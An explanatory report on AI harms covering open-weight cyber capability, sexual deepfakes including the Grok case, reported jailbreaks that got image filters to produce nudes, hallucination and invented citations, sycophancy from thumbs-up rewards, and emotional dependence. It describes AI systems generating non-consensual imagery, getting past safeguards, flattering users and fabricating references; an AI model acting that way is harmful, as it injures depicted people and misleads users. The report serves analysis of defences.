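Whether the release of K3.1 Pro's weights gave attackers new capabilities depends on the comparison. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks in its hacking test, compared with 81% for K3.1 Pro, so by that measure the release added nothing. But AISI describes K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on its simulated networks, which suggests that the release did add something.

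An open model's marginal risk is more complicated to estimate when the baseline is a closed model. The British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the previous Kimi model for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choosing in all 41 tasks involving a component of the Chrome browser, while the best comparison models did so in 20 on average. However, the agencies had switched off the American closed models' safeguards. Attackers normally face the protected versions, so a fair estimate of marginal risk has to consider what they can get from those. If a closed model is easy to jailbreak, an equally capable open one adds less risk, although the closed model's developer can still improve its filters.

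Small increases in harm from successive open models can add up. If, hypothetically, each new model raised the damage from cyberattacks by 5% over the previous level, the damage would be 63% higher after ten releases (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63). Each developer could still truthfully call its own contribution small, because it would be comparing its model with the previous release. In the agencies' assessment, Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for the earlier open model GLM-5.2. On Moonshot's test, the score then rose from 33.3% to 81% with the next Kimi model, a few months later. Comparing a new model with what was openly available a year earlier would show growth that a comparison with last month's release would miss.

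When two companies are about to publish equally capable models, each can argue that its own release makes no difference because the other's will do the same harm. Each is right if the other goes ahead, but the harm would not occur if neither released its model. A company that holds back alone may only delay the harm, which is a reason for rules or agreements that cover several developers.

The same comparison applies to the benefits of a release. If an equally good open model already exists, the hospital and the researcher gain little from another one. A developer who counts only the marginal risk but the full benefit will make almost any release look worthwhile.

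### How long a closed model's defences protect

Once an open model can do what a closed one can, an attacker no longer needs to get past the closed model's filters. The time open models take to catch up therefore roughly limits how long those filters can keep an ability from attackers.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by taking an open model's score on a general index and finding when a public closed model first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. It was still the best open model 29 days later, on December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Several earlier flagship models were about two to six months behind at release.

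The lag appears to be longer for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months in July 2026. Barry's separate estimate for the research organisation Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, was 6 to 7 months. Epoch AI published it by October, before the weights of K3.1 Pro were available.

| Ability measured | Date | Lag |
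|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| General ability, best American open model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 177 days |
| Length of tasks a model can finish (Mozilla) | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Hacking (Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |

AISI's December tests suggest that the hacking lag has broadly held since July, after narrowing from 6–10 months through most of 2025. Even with a stable lag, the hacking ability available to everyone keeps rising. Mythos 5 came out in June with restricted access, and the weights of K3.1 Pro became public about five months later. The two models had matching scores on three simulated networks. They may not be equal in every kind of attack, but the restrictions on Mythos 5 now protect much less than they did in June.

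Five months can still be valuable if defenders use them. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a previous model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. If defenders fixed 15% of the remaining dangerous flaws each month, 61% would be left after three months and 44% after five. The most important flaws may also be the slowest to disappear, since many organisations install updates late. Protection against a new biological threat would probably take longer still, because developing and distributing a vaccine is much slower than repairing software.

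## Why does non-consensual sexual imagery persist?

People keep making sexual deepfakes even though developers, platforms and lawmakers have used filters, cleaned training data, watermarks and criminal law against them. Delaying the spread of the technology helps much less here than it does with hacking, where defenders can use the time to repair their software. The people shown in deepfakes have no similar repair to make.

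### What the counts measure

For adults, the best measure is probably still the ten-country survey in which 2.2% of respondents reported such images of themselves. It counts people who know they are victims, not images or police reports.

The most detailed figures on children come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts find abuse material online, assess it under British law and work to have it removed. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos for 2025. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports the charity's newer count of images alone. The charity also counts the reports it receives, in *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). It helps run Report Remove, a helpline for under-18s in the UK whose nude or sexual pictures are online or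 might end up there, and gives the helpline's figures in *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier count | Latest count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made images | 4,512 in 2025 | 6,310 in the first half of 2026 | Images that analysts found and judged illegal |
| AI-made videos | 13 in 2024 | 3,443 in 2025 | Videos that analysts found and judged illegal |
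| Reports with AI-made material | 193 in 2024 | 491 in 2025 | Reports, each of which may contain many images |
| Children's reports of faked pictures | 397 in 2025 | 420 in the first half of 2026 | Reports in which a child believed at least one picture was faked, with AI or otherwise |

All four measures rose, but by very different amounts. Reports rose by 154% in 2025, while the combined number of images and videos rose by only 14%. That 14% implies a total of about 7,000 in 2024, almost all of it still images. If the counts are comparable, still images fell by about a third in 2025, while videos rose from almost none to thousands. The 40% rise in images in the first half of 2026 is therefore measured against a low year. Even so, at that pace the total for 2026 would be about 12,600, well above 2024.

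None of these figures counts victims. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some creators make large sets of images of the same child. Girls appear in 98% of the 2026 images for which analysts recorded age and sex. AI-made material is still a small part of the abuse material the analysts handle, but it is more extreme. In *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, Jacques (2026) writes that 65% of the AI-made videos fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other videos.

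The helpline's figures most closely reflect the experience of the children depicted. Analysts confirmed that 268 of the 420 reports in early 2026 involved illegal material, already more than the 221 in all of 2025. Children have only been able to mark a picture as faked since 2025, so some of the rise may come from more of them using that option. The figures also leave out children who tell nobody.

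Analysts can count only the images they find. In 11 days around the start of 2026, X's chatbot Grok produced more than 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of minors, according to *OpenAI and Google take steps to avoid abusive AI imagery*, a summary of a CNET report. The 23,000 figure is almost three times the charity's total for 2025. The comparison is rough because "sexualised" can include pictures of people in swimwear, which may not be illegal. Still, it suggests that a single popular tool can produce more in two weeks than a specialist organisation identifies in a year.

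### Where the pictures come from

Some non-consensual sexual images come from mainstream tools whose limits are weak or were added late, and others come from nudify apps. The Internet Watch Foundation finds that a single app can now do what once required several tools and some technical skill. It has also found AI-made abuse material on companion-chatbot sites and in adverts on mainstream social media, so people can come across it without looking for it.

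The remaining source of this imagery is open-weight image models. *Low-rank adaptation* lets a user train a small add-on file instead of the whole model, and a few photographs of a person are enough to teach a model to reproduce that person's likeness. The add-ons are easy to make and copy, which helps explain how users could re-upload thousands of them after Civitai's ban.

Many open models can produce this imagery without any alteration. AInauten's *Hugging Face is being used to easily undress women and children* reports that AI Forensics, a European non-profit, tested nine of the top image-editing models on the model host Hugging Face. Seven readily followed simple requests to undress women, while Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT blocked such requests. Those seven models had hardly any safeguards to bypass. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that open-weight models were used to make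 every fake nude for which a report identified the tool.

### The Grok case

In late 2025, X users could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes users needing only a few words and a picture to make images that undressed children, placed them in sexual positions and sometimes showed them being hurt. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, the safety team at xAI, Grok's developer, had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

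Regulators reacted within days. Ofcom, the British media regulator, wrote to X in early January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, as the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026) reports. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 8 January, the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026.

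On 14 January, xAI announced that it had restricted image editing. Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026) called this a rare win for regulators. However, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains that the restriction reportedly covered Grok's public posts but not the separate Grok assistant on X, and that it depended partly on the user's location. The next morning, people in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate pictures of real people in swimwear. *X Restricts AI Image Tools After EU Pressure Over Sexualised Deepfakes* (Tsimitakis, 2026) also reported that users could still digitally undress people in other applications.

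On 26 January, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks from Grok, according to Cyprus Mail's *Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026). The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce such risks. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

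*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* notes that the Commission could fine X up to 6% of its annual revenue. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December, more than ten months after opening the investigation. Vergnolle argues that if the EU cannot enforce its rules on material that is so clearly illegal, it has little chance of enforcing them against disputed harms such as disinformation or addictive design.

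Grok's safeguards were still weak in later tests. In July, the security company Mindgard used a simple prompt to get pictures of nude women from Grok without explicitly asking for them, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). The test did not show whether users could still get Grok to undress people in photographs, which was the original problem.

Other companies already had basic safeguards against requests for non-consensual sexual imagery, and xAI restricted its tool within about ten days of Ofcom's letter, so a lack of technical knowledge doesn't explain what happened in January. Vergnolle concludes that xAI removed its guardrails, or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value. The evidence for that motive is indirect, but the quick change under pressure suggests xAI could have acted earlier.

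### How well-defended tools performed

ChatGPT and Gemini block direct requests to undress someone, but determined users can still get past their safeguards. In February 2026, Mindgard obtained nude deepfakes of public figures from ChatGPT. Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* reports that OpenAI fixed the weakness, but that the researchers later showed the BBC a new image made with a different approach. Malwarebytes says neither OpenAI's request filter nor its check on the finished picture stopped the jailbreak that Mindgard demonstrated to the BBC.

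In October, security researchers got recent image models from OpenAI and Google to produce nude pictures. Their method worked fairly consistently, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026), which summarises an Ars Technica report. Kern (2026), in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, adds that newer models were reportedly more vulnerable than older ones.

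This October result and the 0.52% failure rate for sexual prompts in OpenAI's own September test can both be right, despite seeming to conflict. OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts, while the researchers looked for a method that worked and then repeated it. The low rate is a better guide to what happens when someone asks a few times and gives up, while the October result matters more for people willing to search for a method or copy one from somebody else.

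### What each defence stops

A request filter stops people who ask plainly for sexual images, as many of those who made them with Grok did. It has more trouble determining whether the person pictured has consented. A woman editing her own holiday photograph and a colleague who has copied it can upload the same file with the same words, so no threshold can separate their requests. A developer can avoid the problem by refusing all sexual edits of photographs of real people. This inconveniences some legitimate users, such as swimwear retailers, but the inconvenience is small compared with the harm to someone who never agreed.

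A company can run one program on finished pictures to detect nudity and another to detect recognisable faces, then block pictures that contain both. These checks work however the user phrased the request, but someone has to decide what counts as undressing. *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that in tests by *The Guardian*, chatbots from OpenAI, Google and xAI removed hijabs from simulated portraits while refusing some requests to remove dresses. A nudity check isn't designed to flag a woman's uncovered hair, even though the edit may humiliate her. A broader rule could cover this, but it would also block harmless changes of clothing.

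Removing sexual images from the training data makes a model worse at producing them, and abuse material should be excluded regardless. However, a model can combine things it learned from separate images, so removing only the illegal ones may not be enough. The Internet Watch Foundation also warns that offenders can retrain a model on photographs of real abuse, which harms the children in them again. It is disputed whether every developer excludes abuse material. Vergnolle cites a lawsuit accusing xAI of training its model on child sexual abuse material.

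Image matching happens later, when someone tries to share a picture. A program reduces each known picture to a short fingerprint, then checks the fingerprints of new uploads against the list. A simple version shrinks the picture to 64 grey squares and uses one bit to record whether each square is brighter or darker than average. Resizing a picture changes only a few of the 64 bits, while an unrelated picture would differ in about 32.

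If the platform treated fingerprints that differ by ten bits or fewer as a match, and the bits behaved like coin tosses, an unrelated picture would match a given entry about once in 100 million times. But with a million entries on the list, about 1% of unrelated pictures would match at least one. A platform with a large list therefore needs longer fingerprints or a lower limit on differing bits.

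Unlike the other technical defences, matching works whichever tool made the picture, including a nudify app or an altered open model, as long as the platform checks uploads. When a child contacts Report Remove, the Internet Watch Foundation can sometimes have an illegal picture blocked before anyone posts it. But matching can't recognise a picture that nobody has reported, and an image generator can make a new one in seconds. Matching limits repeated sharing, which is a large part of the harm for many victims, but it doesn't prevent the first picture from being made.

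App stores and payment companies can make an undressing service harder to find and less profitable. Such pressure helped bring about Civitai's ban. It works on businesses that need customers, but has little effect on free models or people who share files without charging. A service removed from an app store may also continue as a website.

### Why a label does not help the person depicted

The woman in a sexual deepfake knows that it is synthetic, and everyone who sees it may know too. In the Grok case, the chatbot's own account posted the pictures on X. This was an obvious sign that AI had made them, but they still humiliated people.

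Labels are even less useful against threats. The Internet Watch Foundation warns that such pictures expose children to sexual extortion and intimidation. A teenager whose classmate threatens to send a fake nude to the whole school may not be reassured to know that a detector could identify it as fake.

A reliable mark would be more useful to investigators. The charity's analysts often recognise AI-made pictures only because they already know the victims depicted in them. Better identification could help the police find children who are being abused now. It could also help counter what the charity calls the "deepfake defence", in which offenders claim that genuine evidence of abuse came from an AI system. But a missing mark would not prove that a picture was genuine.

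### What the law has changed

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Lawyers usually interpret "intimate" to mean nude, so it is unclear whether the Act covers pictures that show someone in underwear or a bikini, as many of Grok's reportedly did. The Act also criminalizes only publication, so a person who makes a picture but doesn't share it may not break this law.

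Other laws apply to the tools themselves, so authorities can act before there is a victim. The UK has made it illegal to adapt or distribute AI models designed to produce child sexual abuse material (bdnews24.com, *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*, 2026). An amendment to the EU's AI Act bans AI nudification tools and AI-generated child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Authorities still need someone to act against, and the operator of an app with paying customers is a much easier target than an anonymous person who uploads a file.

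The EU ban is too new for anyone to know its effect. The criminal part of the Take It Down Act was in force when the Grok pictures appeared, so it evidently did not deter everyone, though there might have been more pictures without it. The British counts kept rising in 2026, but they include material from around the world, so no one can use them to isolate the effect of a British law.

There is better evidence that pressure changes how large companies behave. X restricted Grok while regulators in several countries were threatening action, and OpenAI and Google tightened their own safeguards after the scandal. Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed another ban before it had enforced its existing rules. That objection is reasonable for X, which the Digital Services Act plainly covers, but weaker for a small nudify app, because the duty to assess risks applies only to very large platforms. In September,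 the UK regulator Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

### Coverage and efficacy in this case

The formula for residual risk multiplies coverage by efficacy. For sexual deepfakes, mainstream filters appear to work well against plain requests but much less well against people who have learned a working jailbreak. Coverage is the larger problem. It is close to zero for nudify apps and for open models on private computers. A better filter on ChatGPT would not have prevented any of the images made with Grok, where coverage was very low before 14 January.

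X's partial restriction also shows that filter coverage can vary within one company. If a filter checks requests made in public posts but not those made through the assistant, users can switch to the assistant without opening a new account.

How much harm moves elsewhere when a product blocks these images depends on its users. A determined offender whom ChatGPT refuses can download an open model, but someone who used Grok to undress a stranger in a photo on X because it took one sentence might not bother. Nobody has measured how many Grok users were of each kind, but the enormous number of pictures they generated in 11 days suggests that ease of use attracted many people who would not have looked for a specialist tool. If so, even an imperfect filter on a popular product prevents a good deal of harm.

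Image matching then reduces what remains. It covers only sharing on platforms that check uploads, and its efficacy depends on how many of the pictures are already on the list those platforms check against. It can't undo the harm from a picture already passed round a school, or from a threat to publish one.

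## Which harms need no attacker and no forbidden answer?

Some harms come from conversations in which nobody intends harm and no message breaks a rule, unlike requests for sexual deepfakes, which most AI companies forbid. A lawyer may get a convincing reference to a case that does not exist, or a lonely person may spend every evening with a friendly chatbot. The harm depends on facts outside the text, months of repetition, or how much the user trusts the answer, none of which is visible in a single message.

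### Why models make up facts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traced hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, to two causes. A model's initial training on raw text makes some errors unavoidable, and the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing.

Their proof starts with a task that is easier than writing: sorting true statements from false ones. Take a pile made up half of true statements from the training text and half of random falsehoods. A language model can sort it by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that

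share of false output ≥ 2 × share of the pile sorted wrongly − V/E − δ.

V is the number of acceptable answers to a question and E is the number of wrong ones. For a birthday, V is 2 (the right date or "I don't know") and E is 364, so V/E is tiny. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training text. The first stage of training keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict its training text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

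A model can learn to tell correct spellings from mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. If the model's training data never mentions a person, it cannot tell which birthday is right, and the formula implies that it will also generate wrong dates.

To estimate how often this happens, the researchers borrowed a method from Alan Turing. Suppose someone reads 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people who appear only once. About 20% of the next mentions will then concern people the reader has not yet come across. A model that imitates such text states birthdays as confidently as the people who wrote it, but for an unfamiliar person it has to guess, and 364 out of 365 guesses are wrong. For arbitrary facts like these, the bound becomes

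share of false output ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and s is the share of them that state a fact found only once in the training data. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. If s is 20%, N is 100 million and δ is zero, at least 18% of the model's statements about birthdays will be false.

This doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a list of known answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program declines far more often than the people who wrote the training text, so its δ is large and it escapes the bound. Later training can also make a chatbot decline more often.

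The theory also simplifies what counts as true. It extends a theorem by Kalai and Vempala in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) notes that, under that theorem, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something absent from Wikipedia, even something correct. The 2025 version separates true statements from false ones but assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, which should make the actual hallucination rate higher than the bound.

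### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while answering "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing always scores at least as well. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

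One proposal is to subtract points for mistakes and state the scoring rule in each question. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. To reward answering only when a model's confidence is above t, the test subtracts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The table shows the expected score for an answer.

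| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

In their view, a separate hallucination test would not be enough, because a cautious model would still rank lower on all the other tests. They want the tests that developers already compete on to penalize wrong answers.

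This has started to happen. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that penalises wrong answers, among the nine tests in the company's main ranking. Artificial Analysis also runs a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam, a test that gave no credit for "I don't know", with an option to decline. In AA-Omniscience, a wrong answer cancels a right one, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of t = 0.5. A model maximising its score would answer when it was only 51% sure, which is too low a standard for a drug dose or a legal brief.

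### How often current models hallucinate

AA-Omniscience also produces the most widely quoted hallucination rates, which are easy to misread. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) defines the rate as how often a model gave a wrong answer, instead of admitting that it did not know, among the questions it could not answer correctly. This fits the published figures better than the definition in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, which is wrong answers divided by all answers. The latter gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro 54% accuracy and a rate of 88%, which cannot both be shares of the same total. Under the first definition, Gemini 3 Pro would have been wrong on 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives roughly its published net score of 13.

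| Model | When | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | First version of the test | 88% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | June 2026 | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 48% |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 28% |
| LFM3-1.7B | Late 2026 | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Late 2026 | 4% |

The late 2026 figures come from Artificial Analysis. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4%, which means it gives wrong answers to fewer than 4% of all the questions. A low rate does not mean that a model knows much, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, so it answers at most 21% of the questions wrong, and fewer if it declines some.

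These questions are deliberately difficult, so the rates don't apply to everyday use. The test has also changed since its first version. Still, Google's fall from 88% to 4% is so large that it probably reflects a real change in behaviour. It supports the argument that models guess less when developers have a reason to discourage guessing.

### Invented citations

In 2023, a judge in Manhattan punished two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, later built a database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It held 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

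The quarterly count has fallen during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mainly credits better models, but some of the fall may disappear as more decisions are added to the database. The four figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years. The database held only 712 when 2025 ended, so more than 200 were added later, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too.

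Most of these cases involve people without a lawyer, but Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers. Charlotin now thinks that hallucinations are not a major problem for the courts. Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) summarises a study that partly supports this. The study covered millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid citations. One reason it gives is that people are bad at citing cases too. A single invented case can still waste hours of a court's time, and it may harm the client more.

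The increase is clearer in science. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found a sharp rise in references to works that do not exist, conservatively estimated at 146,932 in 2025 alone. Checks by journals and preprint servers caught only a fraction of them.

An invented court case looks exactly like a real one, so an ordinary answer filter cannot catch it, but a program that consults a database can. The Free Law Project, a non-profit, offers a free tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it cannot find. Hicks explains that the tool does not check whether a real case supports the lawyer's point, so someone still has to read the case. In recent tests of AI-written briefs, strong models also sometimes conceded points their client did not need to give up, an error that no database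 lookup would reveal.

Connecting the model to a legal database reduces fabrication but doesn't eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which commercial research tools that look up sources still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases. Software might also detect false citations automatically. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson built a test for such detection in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) by planting false citations in 1,300 excerpts from briefs.

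### How approval can teach flattery

Users usually can't check a chatbot's opinion of them the way they can check a citation, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues studied the human comparisons that developers use for alignment training and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. In the standard preference-training formula, β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. If agreement earned a reward β higher, its odds would rise by a factor of about 2.7, and a model that had wrongly agreed with users 30% of the time would do so 54% of the time.

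Something similar happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o so flattering that the company began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it because its standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. Its release checks included no specific test for flattery. OpenAI has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

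Users may not want AI models to stop flattering them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more. A company that relies on satisfaction scores would therefore count flattery as an improvement, even if it made things worse for the user's friend or partner.

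A filter cannot reliably tell whether the sentence "You were right to leave" is flattery or good advice. Developers can measure flattery by asking a model the same question twice, with the user taking the opposite side the second time, and checking whether the answer changes. Alignment training can then address it, provided the developer accepts some loss of user approval.

### Emotional dependence and users in crisis

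Chalkidis and Søgaard list flattery, human-like behaviour and constant availability among the features that may encourage addiction. Loneliness and distress make users more vulnerable. In the largest experiment on the subject, Fang and colleagues (2025), at MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Heavier users ended the study lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But the study was quite short and had no group without a chatbot. Participants also chose how much to use ChatGPT, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

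De Freitas and colleagues, however, found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to a companion app relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, with benefits over a week. The two findings could both be true if conversations with an app comfort people at the time but replace other company over several months. Neither study lasted long enough to show whether this happens.

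The gravest cases involve suicide. A couple whose 16-year-old son had taken his own life sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and given him information about self-harm, as Saha and colleagues recount. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

That month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentioned suicide, but give an answer that broke its rules after many more messages. Wolf and colleagues' theorem that a long enough prompt can bring out a model's rare behaviour suggests how this could happen without an attacker, because a long, despairing conversation is also a long prompt.

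OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% was roughly 1.2 million people. The estimates do not show that ChatGPT caused their distress, since many would have been unwell anyway and some may have found ChatGPT helpful.

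The same document describes improvements made with more than 170 clinicians. In difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 followed OpenAI's rules 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. On emotional reliance, the figure rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI also reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations. The company ran these tests itself, against its own rules. They measure the quality of answers, not whether users recovered or spent less time with the chatbot.

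### Tests with young people

Two tests from 2025, which Saha and colleagues cite, suggest that safeguards were weak for teenagers. In the first, reported in *YouthSafe* by Yu and colleagues, even the best existing moderation system missed about one in three risky conversations between young people and generative AI. The test used 12,449 labelled excerpts covering 78 kinds of risk, including grooming and emotional over-reliance. Yu and colleagues also trained their own filter, which did better on these excerpts.

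A filter that misses one in three risky passages would still flag at least one of five in a conversation 99.6% of the time, if its mistakes were independent. Repetition would then help the defence, just as retries help an attacker. But if the risk in all five passages is over-reliance, a filter that does not detect over-reliance at all will miss them all.

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (2025), by Brewster and colleagues, reports a second test. The researchers posed as teenagers in crisis and presented 25 chatbots with situations involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or drug use. Companion chatbots responded appropriately 22% of the time, compared with 83% for general assistants. Companions referred the supposed teenager to suitable help in 11% of cases, compared with 73% for general assistants. The sample was small, but the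 large gap suggests that better answers were technically possible, because other products already gave them.

Companies have changed their products since these tests. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and later began estimating users' ages. Character.AI, one of the largest companion services, stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. An age limit works without recognising each risky message, but it depends on identifying young users correctly and does not protect vulnerable adults.

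Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that detecting dependence may require moderation across whole conversations and across several of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain kind of message is 5% more likely to come from a user who is becoming dependent than from anyone else. One such message is very weak evidence. If the messages were independent, a hundred of them would multiply the odds that the user is becoming dependent by 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130. But if only one user in a thousand was becoming dependent, a user who sent those hundred messages would have only a 12% chance of being one of them. That would be enough evidence to gently suggest a break, but not to close the account. The company would also have to analyse months of intimate conversations, which is itself a privacy risk.

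### Loss of skill

A correct, harmless answer can still leave the user worse off by replacing practice. In classroom studies reviewed by Saha and colleagues, children copied AI-written stories and asked for complete solutions before trying a problem. Students also asked the AI system questions they would otherwise have asked classmates.

The best evidence comes from experiments that later test people without AI. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave some Turkish high-school students an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot for maths practice and others a version that offered hints prepared with teachers. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had programmers learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, compared a specially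 designed AI tutor with good university physics classes.

In a fourth, observational study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured how often Polish doctors who had begun to use AI in some colonoscopies found precancerous growths in those they still did without it.

| Study | People | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani | About 1,000 students | Four 90-minute sessions | Ordinary chatbot: exam marks 17% lower than without AI. Hint version: no clear difference |
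| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | One session | Quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without |
| Kestin | 194 students | Two lessons | More than twice the learning gain with the AI tutor |
| Budzyń | 19 doctors | Three months before and after | Detection without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% of examinations |

The results differ mainly because the tools worked differently. Students who could ask for the solution learned less, while those whose tutor guided them through the steps did as well as or better than a comparison group. The students in Turkey did much better on practice problems with either chatbot, so a teacher would not have foreseen the exam results from their practice work.

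Only the Polish study concerns skills that people already had. Its result is worrying, but something else, such as the doctors' workload, may have changed over the six months. The software also recognised images rather than generating text. The three experiments measured what people learned over hours or days, so they cannot show whether years of use would erode an experienced person's judgement.

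Losing a skill is harmful when the person needs it to check the machine's output, as a lawyer does with citations, or to work when the machine is unavailable. Losing other skills can be harmless, as with long division, which few people miss doing by hand.

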